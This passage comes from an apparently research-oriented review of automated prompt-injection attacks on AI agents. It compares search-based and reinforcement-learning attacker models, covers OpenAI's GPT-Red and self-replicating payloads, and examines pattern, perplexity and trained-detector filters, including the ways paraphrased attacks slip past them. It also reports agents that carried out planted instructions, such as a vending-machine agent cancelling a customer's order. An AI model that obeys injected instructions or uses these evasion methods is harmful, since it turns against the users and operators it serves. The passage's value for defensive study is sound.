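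The Google researchers first tried TAP's original scoring, in which a judge rates each response, but it did not help because an injection either succeeds or fails. To give partial credit, they replaced the judge's rating with edit distance, the number of character edits needed to turn the model's output into the call the attacker wants.

Their target model and tasks were different, so the 99.8% and the 0% are not directly comparable. Still, the two results make it likely that TAP failed in Shen and colleagues' tests partly because of its scoring, and that a better-adapted TAP would have done well. TIP's score could have the same problem, since it gives no partial credit within a trial. In the undefended tests, TIP found working payloads too early for this to matter.

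The saving in queries may not matter much to an attacker, because the search runs once, before the attack, and the server can then give the same payload to every user. The Google researchers put the cost of a highly successful payload against Gemini 2.0 Flash at under $10, even when the search took thousands of queries. A low query count would be more useful against a service that watches for repeated attempts.

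### What the ablation supports

To find out which parts of TIP matter, Shen and colleagues removed three of them, one at a time, and measured the success rate again.

| Target model | No defence feedback | No strategy guidance | No path history | Full TIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 37.7% | 73.0% | 95.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.0% | 63.2% | 83.4% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 1.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
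| Llama3.3-70B | 0.0% | 45.0% | 61.0% | 100.0% |

They describe the zeros as TIP's results against a trained detector when it has no information about the defence. But the full-TIP figures are identical, on all four models, to their results for the shipping tool with *no* defence. With the detector in place, success rates for the shipping tool ranged from 68.2% to 98.0%, and none of the four matches the table. The zeros and the full-TIP figures therefore seem to come from different conditions, so the gap between them can't be attributed to removing one component.

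At least some of the table's results are probably for defended agents. Information about defences should make little difference when there are none. It would also be odd for a nearly complete TIP to score zero against undefended agents, since even the fixed payloads succeeded 52% of the time on the shipping tool with Llama3.3-70B and no defence.

The evidence for path history is also less certain because the test conditions are unclear. Removing path history lowered success by 3 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. If this part of the table is for undefended agents, the full search had tested only three payloads on the shipping tool, so the last one had at most two scored ancestors. Putting two earlier attempts in order seems unlikely to add 39 points. Two searches can also end with payloads of different quality by chance, and Shen and colleagues report only one figure per model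 for each version, with no measure of spread.

If the detector was on, the path history had far more attempts to draw from, because the search tested 128 payloads on the shipping tool in that setting. Repeated runs under one stated condition would settle the question. Until then, the experiments by Yang and colleagues are better evidence that a ranked history helps, although their task was harmless.

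### Luck in a score out of 20

A score based on 20 trials depends a good deal on luck. Suppose a fraud payload really works 80% of the time. Its number of successes in 20 trials follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of 18 or more is

190(0.8)¹⁸(0.2)² + 20(0.8)¹⁹(0.2) + (0.8)²⁰ ≈ 0.137 + 0.058 + 0.012 ≈ 0.21.

About one in five such payloads would therefore pass the 0.9 threshold. If the search tested ten of them, at least one would pass about 90% of the time, and the best would score 0.93 on average. For data theft, where 16 successes are enough, a payload that really works 65% of the time has about a 12% chance of passing.

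Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The candidate with the highest score is usually better than average, but it has usually been lucky as well, so its score overstates its quality. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, worked out how large the effect should be for programs that repeatedly revise a text and keep the version that scores best. Let *e* be the standard deviation of the measurement error, and *s* the standard deviation of the candidates' true success rates. In a simplified form of their model, the best of *K* candidates is overstated on average by

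(1 − *h*) σ κ,

where σ = √(*s*² + *e*²), *h* = *s*²/σ², and κ is the expected value of the largest of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution (1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen). For payloads that work about 80% of the time, 20 trials give *e* = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 0.09. If four candidates are all equally good, then *s* = 0, and the winner's score is about 9 points too high. If their true rates vary as much as the measurement error does, the overstatement falls to about 6.5 points, because the winner is then more likely to be truly better.

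Hu and Tang also measured the effect in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks. The final scores were higher than the accuracy on items the loop had never used, by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Their loops reused the same items in every round. TIP draws a new sample for each candidate, so errors should build up less, but picking the highest score still favours candidates that scored well by chance.

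This does not explain away TIP's reported success rates. The 20 requests came from a training set, which implies that Shen and colleagues used other requests for the final tests. Most of their rates are whole percentages, so there were probably about 100 tests per figure. A payload that worked 80% of the time would have about a 2 in 10 billion chance of succeeding in all of 100 new tests. One that worked 97% of the time could plausibly do so, however, so the 100% figures are a little less exact than they look.

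Luck does matter inside the search. If one payload works 80% of the time and another 70%, the worse one will score higher in about 18% of comparisons and tie in another 11%. Pruning will therefore sometimes delete the better payload, and the ranked history will sometimes steer the attacker model toward the worse one. One remedy that needs few extra queries would be to test a payload that passes on 20 more requests before accepting it. A payload that works 80% of the time has about a 4% chance of scoring 18 or more both times.

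### Transfer to larger models

Shen and colleagues also tried the payloads on three models outside the scoring pool. With no defence, TIP succeeded at least 96% of the time on every combination of tool and model. On Qwen2.5-72B it succeeded every time, and on Llama3.3-70B its lowest rate was 98%. TAP's payloads did well only on the fraud tools with Qwen2.5-72B, where they succeeded 98% and 92% of the time. Their success rate never exceeded 54.7% on either Llama model.

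Scoring on several models may well have helped, since a payload that worked on only one of them could not have passed. The results for Llama are the stronger evidence, because the pool contained no Llama model. Qwen2.5-72B is from the same family as one of the pool's models and was also the attacker model, so it was attacked with text it had generated.

Moving from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to models with 70 billion is a less demanding test than it sounds, because a larger or more capable model isn't necessarily more resistant, as AgentDojo's launch results suggested. When Zhan and colleagues tested the Llama 2 family on InjecAgent with a simple prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model followed the planted instruction in 8.7% of cases and the 70-billion-parameter model in 34.0%.

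In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants produced 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. Attacks that beat the most resistant models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that beat vulnerable models rarely worked on more resistant ones. Resistance depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability.

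All four of TIP's main targets are old by the standards of late 2026, and at least two of them are unusually easy to inject. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested injections in documents used to generate compliance material, found average success rates of 89.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and 85.5% on Llama3.1-8B, but only 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5. In *AutoPI* (2026), a prewritten attack succeeded in 10.4% of AgentDojo scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B and in 4.1% on Haiku 5.5. Shen and colleagues attacked only one proprietary model, GPT-4o, in a single demonstration in the code editor VS Code.

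However, a model's age alone doesn't reliably predict how vulnerable it is to injection. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, recorded attack success rates of 22.0% on Llama3.1-8B, 26.3% on the newer GPT-5, and 12.6% on GPT-5.4. Llama3.1-8B completed only 45% of the benchmark's ordinary tasks, so some attacks on it may have failed because it couldn't carry them out.

An attacker facing a newer model can also run the search again. One set of the Google researchers' payloads, optimised against Gemini 2.0, succeeded 92% of the time on that model but 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks. When the researchers ran TAP again, this time against Gemini 2.5, its success rate was 53.6% in the email scenario and 94.6% in the calendar scenario.

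## Other ways of steering the search

TAP and TIP keep the highest-scoring payloads after each round and delete the rest. Other methods return to payloads that did badly at first, give the attacker model a diagnosis of each failure, or train the attacker model itself so that later attacks need less searching. These choices affect how many tests an attack needs and when the attacker has to run them.

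### Returning to a neglected payload

Deleting low-scoring payloads saves tests, but a payload may score badly in a few tests by chance, or may need only one more revision. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) avoids early deletion by choosing payloads with Monte Carlo tree search. The AgentVigil system starts from prewritten payloads called seeds. The search picks a payload from the tree, makes a new version, tests it on the agent, and updates the records of the chosen payload and all its ancestors. Then it picks again from the whole tree.

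Implementations differ in detail, but the standard rule for picking, called UCT, gives each payload *i* the value

*w*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*ᵢ)

and develops the payload with the highest value. Here *n*ᵢ is the number of tests of the payload and its descendants, *w*ᵢ is the number that succeeded, *N* is the total number of tests for the payload and its siblings, and *c* is a constant. The first term is the success rate so far, which favours exploiting what already works. The second is large for payloads with few tests, which favours exploring.

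Suppose payload A has succeeded in 8 of 16 tests and payload B in 1 of 4, so *N* = 20. With *c* = 1, A's value is 0.50 + 0.43 = 0.93 and B's is 0.25 + 0.87 = 1.12. The search develops B, although A has twice its success rate. If B's next two versions both fail, its value drops to 0.88 while A's rises slightly to 0.94, and the search goes back to A. With *c* = 0.5, it would have chosen A from the start. A version of TAP that keeps only one payload would have deleted B without testing any new versions of it.

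AgentVigil succeeded in 71% of cases against an o3-mini agent on AgentDojo, and in 70% against a GPT-4o agent on VWA-adv, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents. Both rates were nearly double those of handwritten attacks in the same tests. Wang, Siu and colleagues also got agents in real-world environments to visit web addresses the attacker chose.

These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran AgentVigil on 510 AgentDojo cases with four newer models, and its success rate ranged from 18.2% to 39.2%. The search added only 3 to 7 percentage points over AgentDojo's own prewritten payloads. Newer models may not account for the whole drop, because *IterInject* used a different selection of cases and was testing AgentVigil as a rival to its own method.

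The choice of seeds probably matters too, since the search builds on them. *CoDeL* (2026), a defence that borrows AgentVigil's approach, begins its tree with 20 handwritten seeds so that it covers several kinds of attack from the start.

### Finding out why a payload failed

A success rate doesn't show whether the agent refused a failed payload or ignored it. IterInject, a method from Chen, Chen and colleagues, sorts every test into one of four outcomes. In the Lisbon example, the attack succeeds if the umbrella reminder appears in the calendar, and partly succeeds if the agent carries out only some of the steps. The payload counts as detected if the agent refuses it as suspicious, and as ignored if the agent just moves the picnic.

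A rule-based program assigns these labels from the agent's visible output and adds a short description of what happened. The attacker model then rewrites the payload using the label, the description and the full history of earlier attempts. If several rewrites in a row bring no improvement, IterInject moves to another seed. It also occasionally writes new seeds based on how recent ones failed. The original seeds came from strategies that people had used in the public competition with 464 participants.

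To decide which seed to try next, IterInject gives 3 points for a success, 2 for a partial success, 1 for a detected payload and 0 for an ignored one. It averages a seed's points over its attempts on each target, sums these averages across targets, and tries the seeds with the highest totals first. A seed that it did not try on some target receives the average for that target, so it isn't ranked low just because it wasn't tested there. Unlike UCT, this rule gives no bonus to seeds that have had few tests.

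The table shows success rates from the comparison by Chen, Chen and colleagues. The InjecAgent figures cover 248 cases of direct harm and data theft.

| Target model | AgentDojo: prewritten | AgentDojo: AgentVigil | AgentDojo: IterInject | InjecAgent: prewritten | InjecAgent: AgentVigil | InjecAgent: IterInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 18.2% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 18.2% | 33.1% |
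| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 23.1% | 26.5% | 2.0% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 39.2% | 47.8% | 3.2% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 29.0% | 32.4% | 3.6% | 53.6% | 64.5% |

IterInject did better overall, but AgentVigil was slightly ahead on GLM-5.1 in AgentDojo and on DeepSeek in InjecAgent. AgentVigil also completed more data thefts on MiniMax, 60.2% against IterInject's 44.5%. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that AgentVigil's broader rewording produces more varied payloads, which may help when an attack takes several steps.

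Their ablation on Qwen3.5-27B is more informative about why iteration works. On InjecAgent's direct-harm cases, the plain instruction never succeeded. Rewriting it repeatedly raised the success rate to 18.3%, and using a seed without rewriting gave 24.2%. Rewriting from a seed reached 66.7%, more than the two gains combined. Giving the attacker model the full history raised this only to 69.2%, but on data-theft cases it raised the rate from 34.4% to 60.2%. Data theft takes two steps, and the history shows which one earlier payloads achieved. This is stronger evidence that showing past attempts helps than TIP's ablation, because the test conditions are clear and the gain is 33 more successes in 128 cases.

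Chen, Chen and colleagues also examined attention inside Qwen3.5-27B. As the payloads improved, the model attended to them more in a band of middle-to-late layers. When they blocked that attention, the agent's behaviour changed in 9 of 28 successful attacks, compared with 4 when they blocked attention in earlier layers and 3 in later ones. The sample is small and most of the attacks still worked, so attention in these layers is at most part of the explanation for their success.

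Another test ran IterInject against the coding agent Claude Code, with MiniMax-M2.1 as the underlying model instead of Claude and all permission requests approved automatically. IterInject achieved five of nine goals, compared with one for a single disguised payload written without feedback.

#### Choosing a tool that fits the task

In *AdapTools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked models that write out their reasoning before they act, and used that reasoning to diagnose why some attacks failed. The agents recognised some payloads as risks or distractions, and they often rejected a payload because the action it requested had nothing to do with the user's task.

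AdapTools addresses each of these problems. When a payload fails, a second model reads the agent's reasoning and the attacker model revises its strategy, up to five times. Strategies that work go into a library. The program later groups similar strategies and merges them if the success rate doesn't fall by more than a set amount. During an attack, the program only has to look up a strategy and write a payload from it.

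AdapTools also chooses which tool the payload should make the agent call. It assumes that the attacker runs a tool server and can see the last tool the agent used. It counts how often one tool follows another in records of harmless sessions, uses these counts to predict what the agent would normally do next, and picks the attack tool closest in meaning to that prediction. For example, an agent that has just checked the weather may well open the calendar next, so an umbrella reminder would fit better than a bank transfer.

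The main tests used a benchmark that Wang, Zhang and colleagues assembled from 3,691 harmless agent sessions and 277 attack tools. On GPT-4.1, AdapTools succeeded 26.1% of the time, compared with 12.0% for the best earlier attack. On Qwen3-8B, the rates were 60.6% and 29.6%. Choosing the tool accounted for 4.7 points of AdapTools' rate on GPT-4.1 and 7.9 points on Qwen3-8B, so most of the improvement came from the strategies. On InjecAgent, its lead over the same earlier attack, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues had reimplemented, shrank to 3.6 and 6.5 points.

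Choosing the tool also changes what the attacker gets. An attacker who wants money gains nothing from a reminder. The success rate for whichever harmful action fits best therefore can't be compared with the rate for one fixed goal, which most of the other studies measure. The attacks were also not discreet, since the share of user tasks that GPT-4.1 completed fell from 66.0% to 44.8%.

### Training the attacker model

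In the methods above, the attacker model's weights stay fixed, so everything it learns about a target has to fit into its input, and most of that is lost when the search ends. Reinforcement learning changes the weights to make payloads like the successful ones more likely. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, applied this to indirect prompt injection. One difficulty it described was that no single grader can judge every goal an attacker might have.

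Several recent methods use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that also trains models to solve mathematics problems. For each case, the attacker model writes a group of payloads and the program tests them all. In the simplest version, a payload that works gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0. The program then works out each payload's advantage,

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / σ,

where *r*ᵢ is the payload's reward, *r̄* is the group's average reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes payloads with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

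If one payload in a group of eight works, the average reward is 0.125 and σ is about 0.33. The successful payload has an advantage of 2.65, and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the eight tests provide no training signal. This happens most of the time against a strong defence. When each payload has a 1% chance of working, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92). An attacker can't control how hard the target is, whereas people who train models on mathematics can start with easy problems.

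#### RL-Hammer and PISmith

RL-Hammer, which Yuxin Wen and colleagues published in October 2025, gets around this by training the attacker model against a weak target and the real one together. A payload that beats only the weak target still receives some reward, so the attacker model has a signal to learn from. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) used RL-Hammer as the adaptive attacker in its study of a defence, and weighted success on the real target three times as heavily as success on the weak one.

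Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, argue that a weak model may teach the wrong lessons, since what works on an undefended model may not work on a well-defended one. Their method, PISmith, trains only on the real target and makes two changes to GRPO:

- **It keeps the payloads varied.** When successes are rare, the attacker model tends to copy the few payloads that happened to work, until it writes nearly the same text every time and stops discovering anything. PISmith adds a reward for variety, but only when variety has fallen below a set level, because a constant reward would push the model towards gibberish. The lower the recent success rate, the larger this reward.
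- **It gives rare successes more weight.** When the average reward falls below a threshold τ, PISmith multiplies the advantage of successful payloads by 1 + (*m* − 1)(τ − *r̄*)/τ, where *m* is the largest multiplier allowed. If *m* is 5 and τ is 0.5, for example, the lone success in the group of eight has its advantage multiplied by 4, from 2.65 to about 10.6.

Each change helps more when combined with the other. Yin, Geng and colleagues trained attackers against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model hardened against injections, and tested them on 13 sets of text tasks such as answering questions about a document. Ordinary GRPO succeeded 5% of the time. Adding only the extra weight on successes raised the rate to 9%, adding only the reward for variety raised it to 57%, and adding both raised it to 87%. RL-Hammer, retrained on the same 100 examples, reached 48%.

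PISmith and RL-Hammer were closer on tasks that involve tools. In InjecAgent, PISmith succeeded 95% to 100% of the time on four target models and RL-Hammer 86% to 98%, while TAP succeeded only 3% to 54% of the time on the same models. PISmith did worse on AgentDojo's longer tasks, succeeding in 62% of single attempts on GPT-4o-mini, 64% on GPT-4.1-nano and only 24% on GPT-5-nano. Training on a wider range of tasks raised the GPT-5-nano rate to 52%, so the first attacker's narrow training explains some of its low rate. Yin and colleagues compared PISmith only with prewritten payloads on AgentDojo, so those results don't show that training an attacker works better than a search there.

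#### Comparing one failure with another

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, changed the reward instead of the training algorithm. In their method, AutoInject, a feedback model compares each new payload with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more effective. The reward is

*R* = α *r*(attack) + β *r*(user's task) + γ *r*(comparison),

where the first two terms record whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent completed the user's task, and the Greek letters are weights. If four payloads all fail but their comparison scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, GRPO can still tell which ones to imitate. The feedback model judges how promising a payload looks and may be wrong, so AutoInject adjusts the weight of this term as training progresses, to stop it from outweighing real successes.

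The attacker model had only 1.5 billion parameters. On the full AgentDojo benchmark, AutoInject succeeded in 58.0% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48.0% on GPT-4.1-nano and 11.5% on GPT-5-nano. The best prewritten payloads reached 23.6%, 20.5% and 1.6%. The weight updates and the comparisons both mattered most on GPT-5-nano, the hardest target. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the full method succeeded 36.6% of the time on that model, compared with 25.0% without the comparisons and 19.4% without the weight updates. On GPT-4.1-nano, the same changes reduced the success rate only from 97.7% to 95.1% and 88.3%.

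Chen, Zhang and Tramèr also report beating TAP on Qwen3-4B, by 42.5% to 36.6%. But Hofer and colleagues got that 36.6% with GPT-5-mini writing TAP's payloads. With GPT-5 they got 44.6%, so the comparison doesn't show that training beats tree search in general. It does suggest that training can bring a tiny model close to a much larger one that hasn't been trained for the task.

Oddly, agents sometimes did better on the user's task when under attack. GPT-5-nano completed 90.2% of user tasks with AutoInject's payloads and 80.4% with no attack. The search is rewarded when the agent finishes the user's task, and it can try up to 260 payloads per case and keep the best, so some of the gain probably comes from having so many chances. A real attacker could seldom see whether the user's task had succeeded, although someone attacking their own copy of an agent could.

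#### When training pays off

An attacker model takes a lot of work to train but very little to use, because it can write a payload for a new case without testing it first. TAP and PAIR start a new search for each case. Yin and colleagues found that PISmith needed fewer queries to the target in total than the search methods they compared it with.

If training an attacker takes *Q* queries and a search takes *q* per case, training takes fewer queries in total once there are more than *Q*/*q* cases. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr allowed RL-Hammer 3,900 queries for training and AutoInject up to 260 per case, and at those limits the totals are equal at 15 cases. Training can take far more queries. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, an RL-Hammer attacker went through 310 training cases 20 times, writing eight payloads per case each time, on five high-end graphics processors. That comes to about 49,600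 payloads, which would equal about 190 searches at 260 queries each. The study trained a new attacker for every target model, so the owner of an agent could force an attacker to train again by changing models, unless the old payloads still worked.

AutoInject's main mode trains afresh on each case, so it doesn't shift the computation in the same way. To get more use from each training run, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr also reused payloads trained on GPT-5-nano against other models. With one fixed attacker goal and 16 banking tasks, the reused payloads succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, about twice RL-Hammer's rate, but 1.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On another set of eight cases, reused payloads succeeded 55.8% of the time on the same Gemini model. With so few cases and such different results, it is hard to predict when a payload will transfer.

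An attack can also combine training with rewriting. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker model the defended system's output and a score, which it reflected on before trying again in the same session. They used GRPO to update the model across many such sessions.

### GPT-Red, OpenAI's internal attacker

OpenAI has the largest trained attacker that a company has described publicly. In December 2025, OpenAI announced an earlier attacker, built to target the agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. According to CyberScoop, this attacker could send a candidate payload to a simulator and see how the browser agent would behave. OpenAI noted that this gave the attacker more information than a pass-or-fail result would. The attacker could also read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outside users.

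Its successor is the subject of OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). GPT-Red is meant to find weaknesses before a model's release and to supply attacks for training new models to resist them. OpenAI trained it by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which attacker and defenders improve together, so GPT-Red has to keep finding new attacks. It earns a reward for making a defending model fail in a way that counts as a valid attack. The defenders earn rewards for both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so they can't win by refusing everything. Each training scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as an email, part of a file or a tool's output.

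Self-play handles sparse success differently from PISmith or AutoInject. If the attacker and defenders improve at a similar pace, the attacker keeps meeting opponents it can sometimes beat. Self-play also takes a lot of compute. OpenAI described the amount it used as on the scale of its largest post-training runs, and it keeps GPT-Red for internal use.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an internal copy of the scenarios from the public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, and human attackers found one in 13%. The comparison counts a scenario as beaten if any attack works, so it depends on how many attempts each side made, and OpenAI doesn't give those numbers. GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first refined its attacks on a simulated copy, then used them on the live agent and achieved all three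 of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. This is direct evidence that an attacker can search on a copy and transfer the result, at least when the copy is close.

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI reported payloads that copy themselves. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes agents that carried out an attacker's task and also copied the payload into an outgoing email or a file, where another agent might read it. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI found these payloads in June, while using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. To succeed in the search, a payload also had to make the target repeat it somewhere public.

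GPT-Red itself may not have found all of these attacks. CBINEWS attributes the email and file cases to a GPT-Red-style model based on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, which attacked a target based on the same model. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found a longer attack through Slack messages that worked on GPT-5.5. All the tool calls were simulated. As Cross points out, the published examples show a single agent copying a payload, not a chain of agents passing it on. OpenAI has since made self-copying one of the goals GPT-Red pursues when it generates attacks for training.

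## How pattern-matching filters work and what they catch

Before the model reads a tool response, a pattern-matching filter normalises the text, compares the result with a list of patterns, and acts on any match.

A pattern can be a fixed phrase, but it is more often a regular expression, which can match many strings. In the Lisbon example, the expression `add (a|another|one more) reminder` would catch a payload containing any of the three phrases it matches. It would miss a payload that asked the assistant to put a note in the calendar. It would also wrongly catch a help page explaining how to add a reminder.

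An attacker can alter a phrase so that a model can still interpret it but its characters no longer match the filter's pattern. To counter this, the filter makes a normalised copy of the text by decoding encoded passages, replacing unusual characters with ordinary ones and evening out the spacing. Normalisation reverses only the alterations that the filter's developers anticipated.

### OpenRouter's filter

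OpenRouter, a company that passes requests from applications to many models, offers a free pattern-matching filter. It takes many of its patterns from a guide by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The filter searches both the original text and a normalised copy, and it tolerates some misspellings.

The customer decides what happens after a match. Flagging records the match and sends the request on unchanged. Redacting replaces the matching words with a marker and sends the rest. Blocking rejects the whole request. If the filter finds a match only in the normalised copy, it cannot locate the exact words to redact in the original, so it removes the whole segment. In the Lisbon example, this might remove the forecast along with the request for a reminder.

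By default, the filter checks the text of user messages and ordinary tool responses. Images, files and some formats that carry search results or retrieved documents pass through unchecked.

False alarms are easy to construct. The filter reports any line that begins with "System:", which an attacker might use to imitate the system prompt. A weather report containing the line "System: low pressure, moving east" would match too. Normalisation also strips accents, so the Czech word for system, *systém*, matches as well. OpenRouter advises customers to start by only flagging matches, to measure how often the filter is wrong on their own traffic.

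OpenRouter also says that pattern screening is "a filter, not a security boundary". Screening reduces the number of known injections that reach the model, but it does not make broad permissions safe. The company tells customers to keep permission checks and human approval at the point where tools run.

### What patterns do well

Pattern matching is fast. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, measured a median of 2.1 milliseconds for their patterns and 18.4 milliseconds for a small trained detector. The gap was wider in Corll's *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), where 75 handwritten patterns took under a millisecond and Prompt Guard 2, a trained detector from Meta, took a median of 49 milliseconds and sometimes more than 300.

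Pattern matching also gives the same result every time for the same text, and an engineer can see which pattern matched and change it. Corll adds that a list of patterns, unlike a language model acting as judge, cannot follow instructions in the text it checks.

How many attacks a pattern list catches depends heavily on how attackers phrase their payloads. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the regular expressions in prompt-shield, an open-source filter, on several collections of attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a simpler list on its own benchmark. The table shows the share of attacks that the patterns caught without other detectors.

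| Attacks | Tested by | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge | Munirathinam | 1,000 | 97.8% |
| InjecAgent | Munirathinam | 2,108 | 85.2% |
| AgentDojo's attacker goals | Munirathinam | 35 | 48.6% |
| Public collections in four languages | Corll | 248 | 14.1% |
| PIDS-Bench | Shire and Kim | 2,070 | 3.5% |
| A public collection from the company deepset | Munirathinam | 60 | 1.7% |

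The three studies used different pattern lists, which accounts for some of the spread, but prompt-shield's list alone caught anywhere from 1.7% to 97.8% of attacks, depending on the dataset. According to Munirathinam, this is because most LLMail-Inject entries directly order the model to override earlier instructions, while most of deepset's attacks are paraphrased.

Across three benchmarks, prompt-shield's patterns caught about 92% of attacks that openly tried to override instructions and about 99% of attempts to steal data, which tend to contain telltale items such as web addresses or account details. The patterns caught only about 37% of attacks that read like ordinary requests.

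Stock phrases make an attack more effective but also easier to detect, because they give the filter something to match. Adding InjecAgent's stock phrase roughly doubled the rate at which GPT-4 followed planted instructions. Patterns caught at least 78.5% of attacks that contained override phrases of this kind, compared with 38.8% of InjecAgent's direct-harm cases without the phrase.

False alarms are rare on everyday text but common on text about security, because a phrase list matches an attack phrase even when an article is only quoting it. Corll found that about 99% of the patterns' alarms were correct. In Shire and Kim's main test, every alarm was correct, but the same patterns flagged 337 of 1,472 harmless prompts (23%) about subjects such as security or the design of system prompts.

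### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter needs no list of phrases, only a language model to run over the text. For a text of *n* tokens, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log P(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁)),

where P is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The filter rejects text above a threshold.

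A perplexity filter can miss a short improbable passage in a long text. Suppose a forecast has 180 tokens with a perplexity of 15, and somebody adds 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 5,000. The whole text then has a perplexity of only about 27. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) therefore also tested a windowed version, which divides the text into chunks and flags the text if any chunk's perplexity is too high. A 20-token window containing only the gibberish would have a perplexity of 5,000.

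Perplexity filtering suits attacks such as GCG, whose payloads tend to look like noise. Google's paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that it worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens and poorly against one that wrote readable text. The paper also notes that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so they can cause false alarms. This is a problem for agents, because tool responses often contain all three. The check can add very little computation, though, because a model computes token probabilities anyway.

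Fluent planted text can even look more natural than the text around it. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested documents that an attacker plants to make a question-answering system give poor answers. It measured AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen planted document has higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.548 and 0.760 on two sets of general questions and 0.197 on financial ones. The planted financial documents had an average perplexity of 11.4, against 20.1 for the clean ones, so a filter that rejected improbable text would have removed genuine documents and kept the planted ones.

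### Trained detectors

A trained detector gives each text a score, and the filter flags texts that score above a threshold. Because the detector combines many features of the text, it can catch wordings that nobody put on a list. Corll trained a simple classifier on short sequences of characters, and it caught 96.0% of the attacks in a test, compared with 14.1% for handwritten patterns. It still ran in under a millisecond.

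The attacks a detector recognises depend on its training examples. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) trained a detector on some types of attack and withheld others. On two types it had been trained on, including indirect injection, the new detector caught every attack, while a published detector from the company ProtectAI caught about 80%. Over the whole test, which included the withheld types, ProtectAI's detector classified 93.6% of texts correctly and the new one 75.5%. Labelling every text malicious would have been correct for 66.0%.

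Detectors can also learn incidental features of their training data, such as length and position. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found this in detectors that read a model's internal activations (*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*).

Harmless instructions cause many of the false alarms. Recipes and software manuals are full of commands, and a detector that receives only the text has no information about whether the user asked for it. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested published detectors on the kind of documents a system retrieves to answer questions. ProtectAI's detector caught 88.8% of the malicious documents and flagged 7.0% of the harmless ones, while Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M caught 90.0% of the malicious documents and flagged 69.0% of the harmless ones.

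High scores on standard tests can hide this problem. Shire and Kim trained a detector that, on text like its training data, missed very few attacks and flagged only about 1% of harmless prompts. But it flagged 31% of harmless prompts on security and related subjects from public collections. Raising the threshold did not solve this, because the detector scored many of these prompts close to the maximum. When Shire and Kim reformatted such prompts, for example by wrapping them in JSON as a tool might, the false-positive rate reached 81%.

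Ahmed and colleagues combined pattern matching with a trained classifier to screen what users typed into a chatbot. The attack success rate fell from 71.4% to 44.2%, averaged over GPT-4o and two small open models, with a false-positive rate of 5.1%. About a third of the attacks arrived in retrieved documents, which this screening did not cover, so the overall figure understates its effect on the attacks it did cover. Adding checks on retrieved documents and on the chatbot's answers brought the success rate down to 11.3%, or 32 attacks. Twelve of these got through with new phrasing that neither the patterns nor the classifier recognised.

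### A keyword search of 1.2 billion pages

Pattern matching takes little computation, which makes it useful for research as well as defence. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages for phrases to find out how common planted instructions are on the public web. They judged trained detectors and perplexity filters too expensive to run on that many pages.

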